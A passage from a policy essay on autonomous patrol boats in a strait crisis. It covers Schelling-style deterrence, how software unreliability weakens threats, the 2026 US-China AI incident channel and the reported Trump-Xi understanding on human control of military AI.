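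Schelling's version of this idea was the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government starts a process it does not fully control. Deploying boats with orders to defend themselves against anything that locks on to them might start such a process. In the strait, the government could announce those orders, admit that it could not recall the boats once the link was down, and leave the enemy to decide whether to switch on its radar.

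The enemy must know about the arrangement and believe that it is irrevocable. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, so it could hardly have used the system to frighten anyone in a crisis. It is harder to convince the enemy that the arrangement is irrevocable when software is involved, because the enemy knows the government could have left itself a hidden way to stop the boats.

The threat must also depend on what the enemy does. Random failures weaken a deterrent because they can start a war even when the enemy holds back. Suppose the enemy would gain 10 units by seizing the strait and lose 200 in a general war. If attacking brings a 6 per cent chance of such a war and holding back brings none, attacking carries an expected loss of 12 units, which outweighs the gain. Now suppose the boats' software is so unreliable that holding back brings a 3 per cent chance of war, while attacking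 still brings 6 per cent. Attacking then adds only 3 percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 6 units, which is less than the gain.

Another War on the Rocks article, on Schelling and AI, predicts that speed, disinformation and reduced human control will bring more chance into crises. Little of that chance would help a government that wanted to make a threat. Schelling compared brinkmanship to climbers roped together near a cliff edge, where one can threaten the other by stepping closer and can step back if the other yields. A fault shared by 500 boats may endanger both sides whatever either government chooses to do.

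Only the government may make such a threat, so a commander must not loosen the boats' settings to impress the enemy.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

If a machine's act is hard to interpret, the American and Chinese governments could at least talk about it. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House and the Chinese State Council each announced a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, though the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also promised a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

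The channel does not appear to be working yet. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December there were no public reports of the channel operating.

The experts who spoke to VOA expected it to deal mainly with accidents outside the battlefield, such as an AI agent breaking into another country's websites or shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear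 command systems.

A shot from an autonomous patrol boat might not count as an AI incident. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI within trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been its main American spokesman. Defence officials hold separate talks. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed with one another. Unless somebody connects the two sets of talks, a call about a patrol boat could reach a trade official who knows nothing about such boats.

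The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) questions the comparison with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, arguing that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, while nobody has defined an AI incident. A definition would help, but it may matter less than the article suggests. The hotline was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, which was not a nuclear incident. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why American aircraft were suddenly flying towards the fighting, and this worked because someone with authority was at each end.

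A line also does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes a similar case for confidence-building measures, the Cold War term for steps that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. Officials who have spoken every month about minor incidents would have some basis for judging whether an explanation of a serious one was true.

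Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency said only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check it.

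The understanding could even make an accident harder to explain. If each side believes that the other lets no machine take a major military action alone, it will assume that a person ordered any such action. A government whose boats struck the mainland by mistake would then have to admit that it had broken the understanding to explain that it had not meant to widen the war.

In the strait, an exchange between automated boats could end before anyone could phone the other side, so a communication channel would be useful only after the first shots. Suppose the boats strike the radar battery while they are out of contact, and the enemy calls to ask whether the strike was ordered. The official who answers may not have heard about it yet. He can say that his government did not order it, but he would probably say so even if it had, and he cannot prove it by recalling boats he cannot reach. Permissions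 with a time limit would help him, because the enemy could check his word by seeing whether the boats stopped on schedule.
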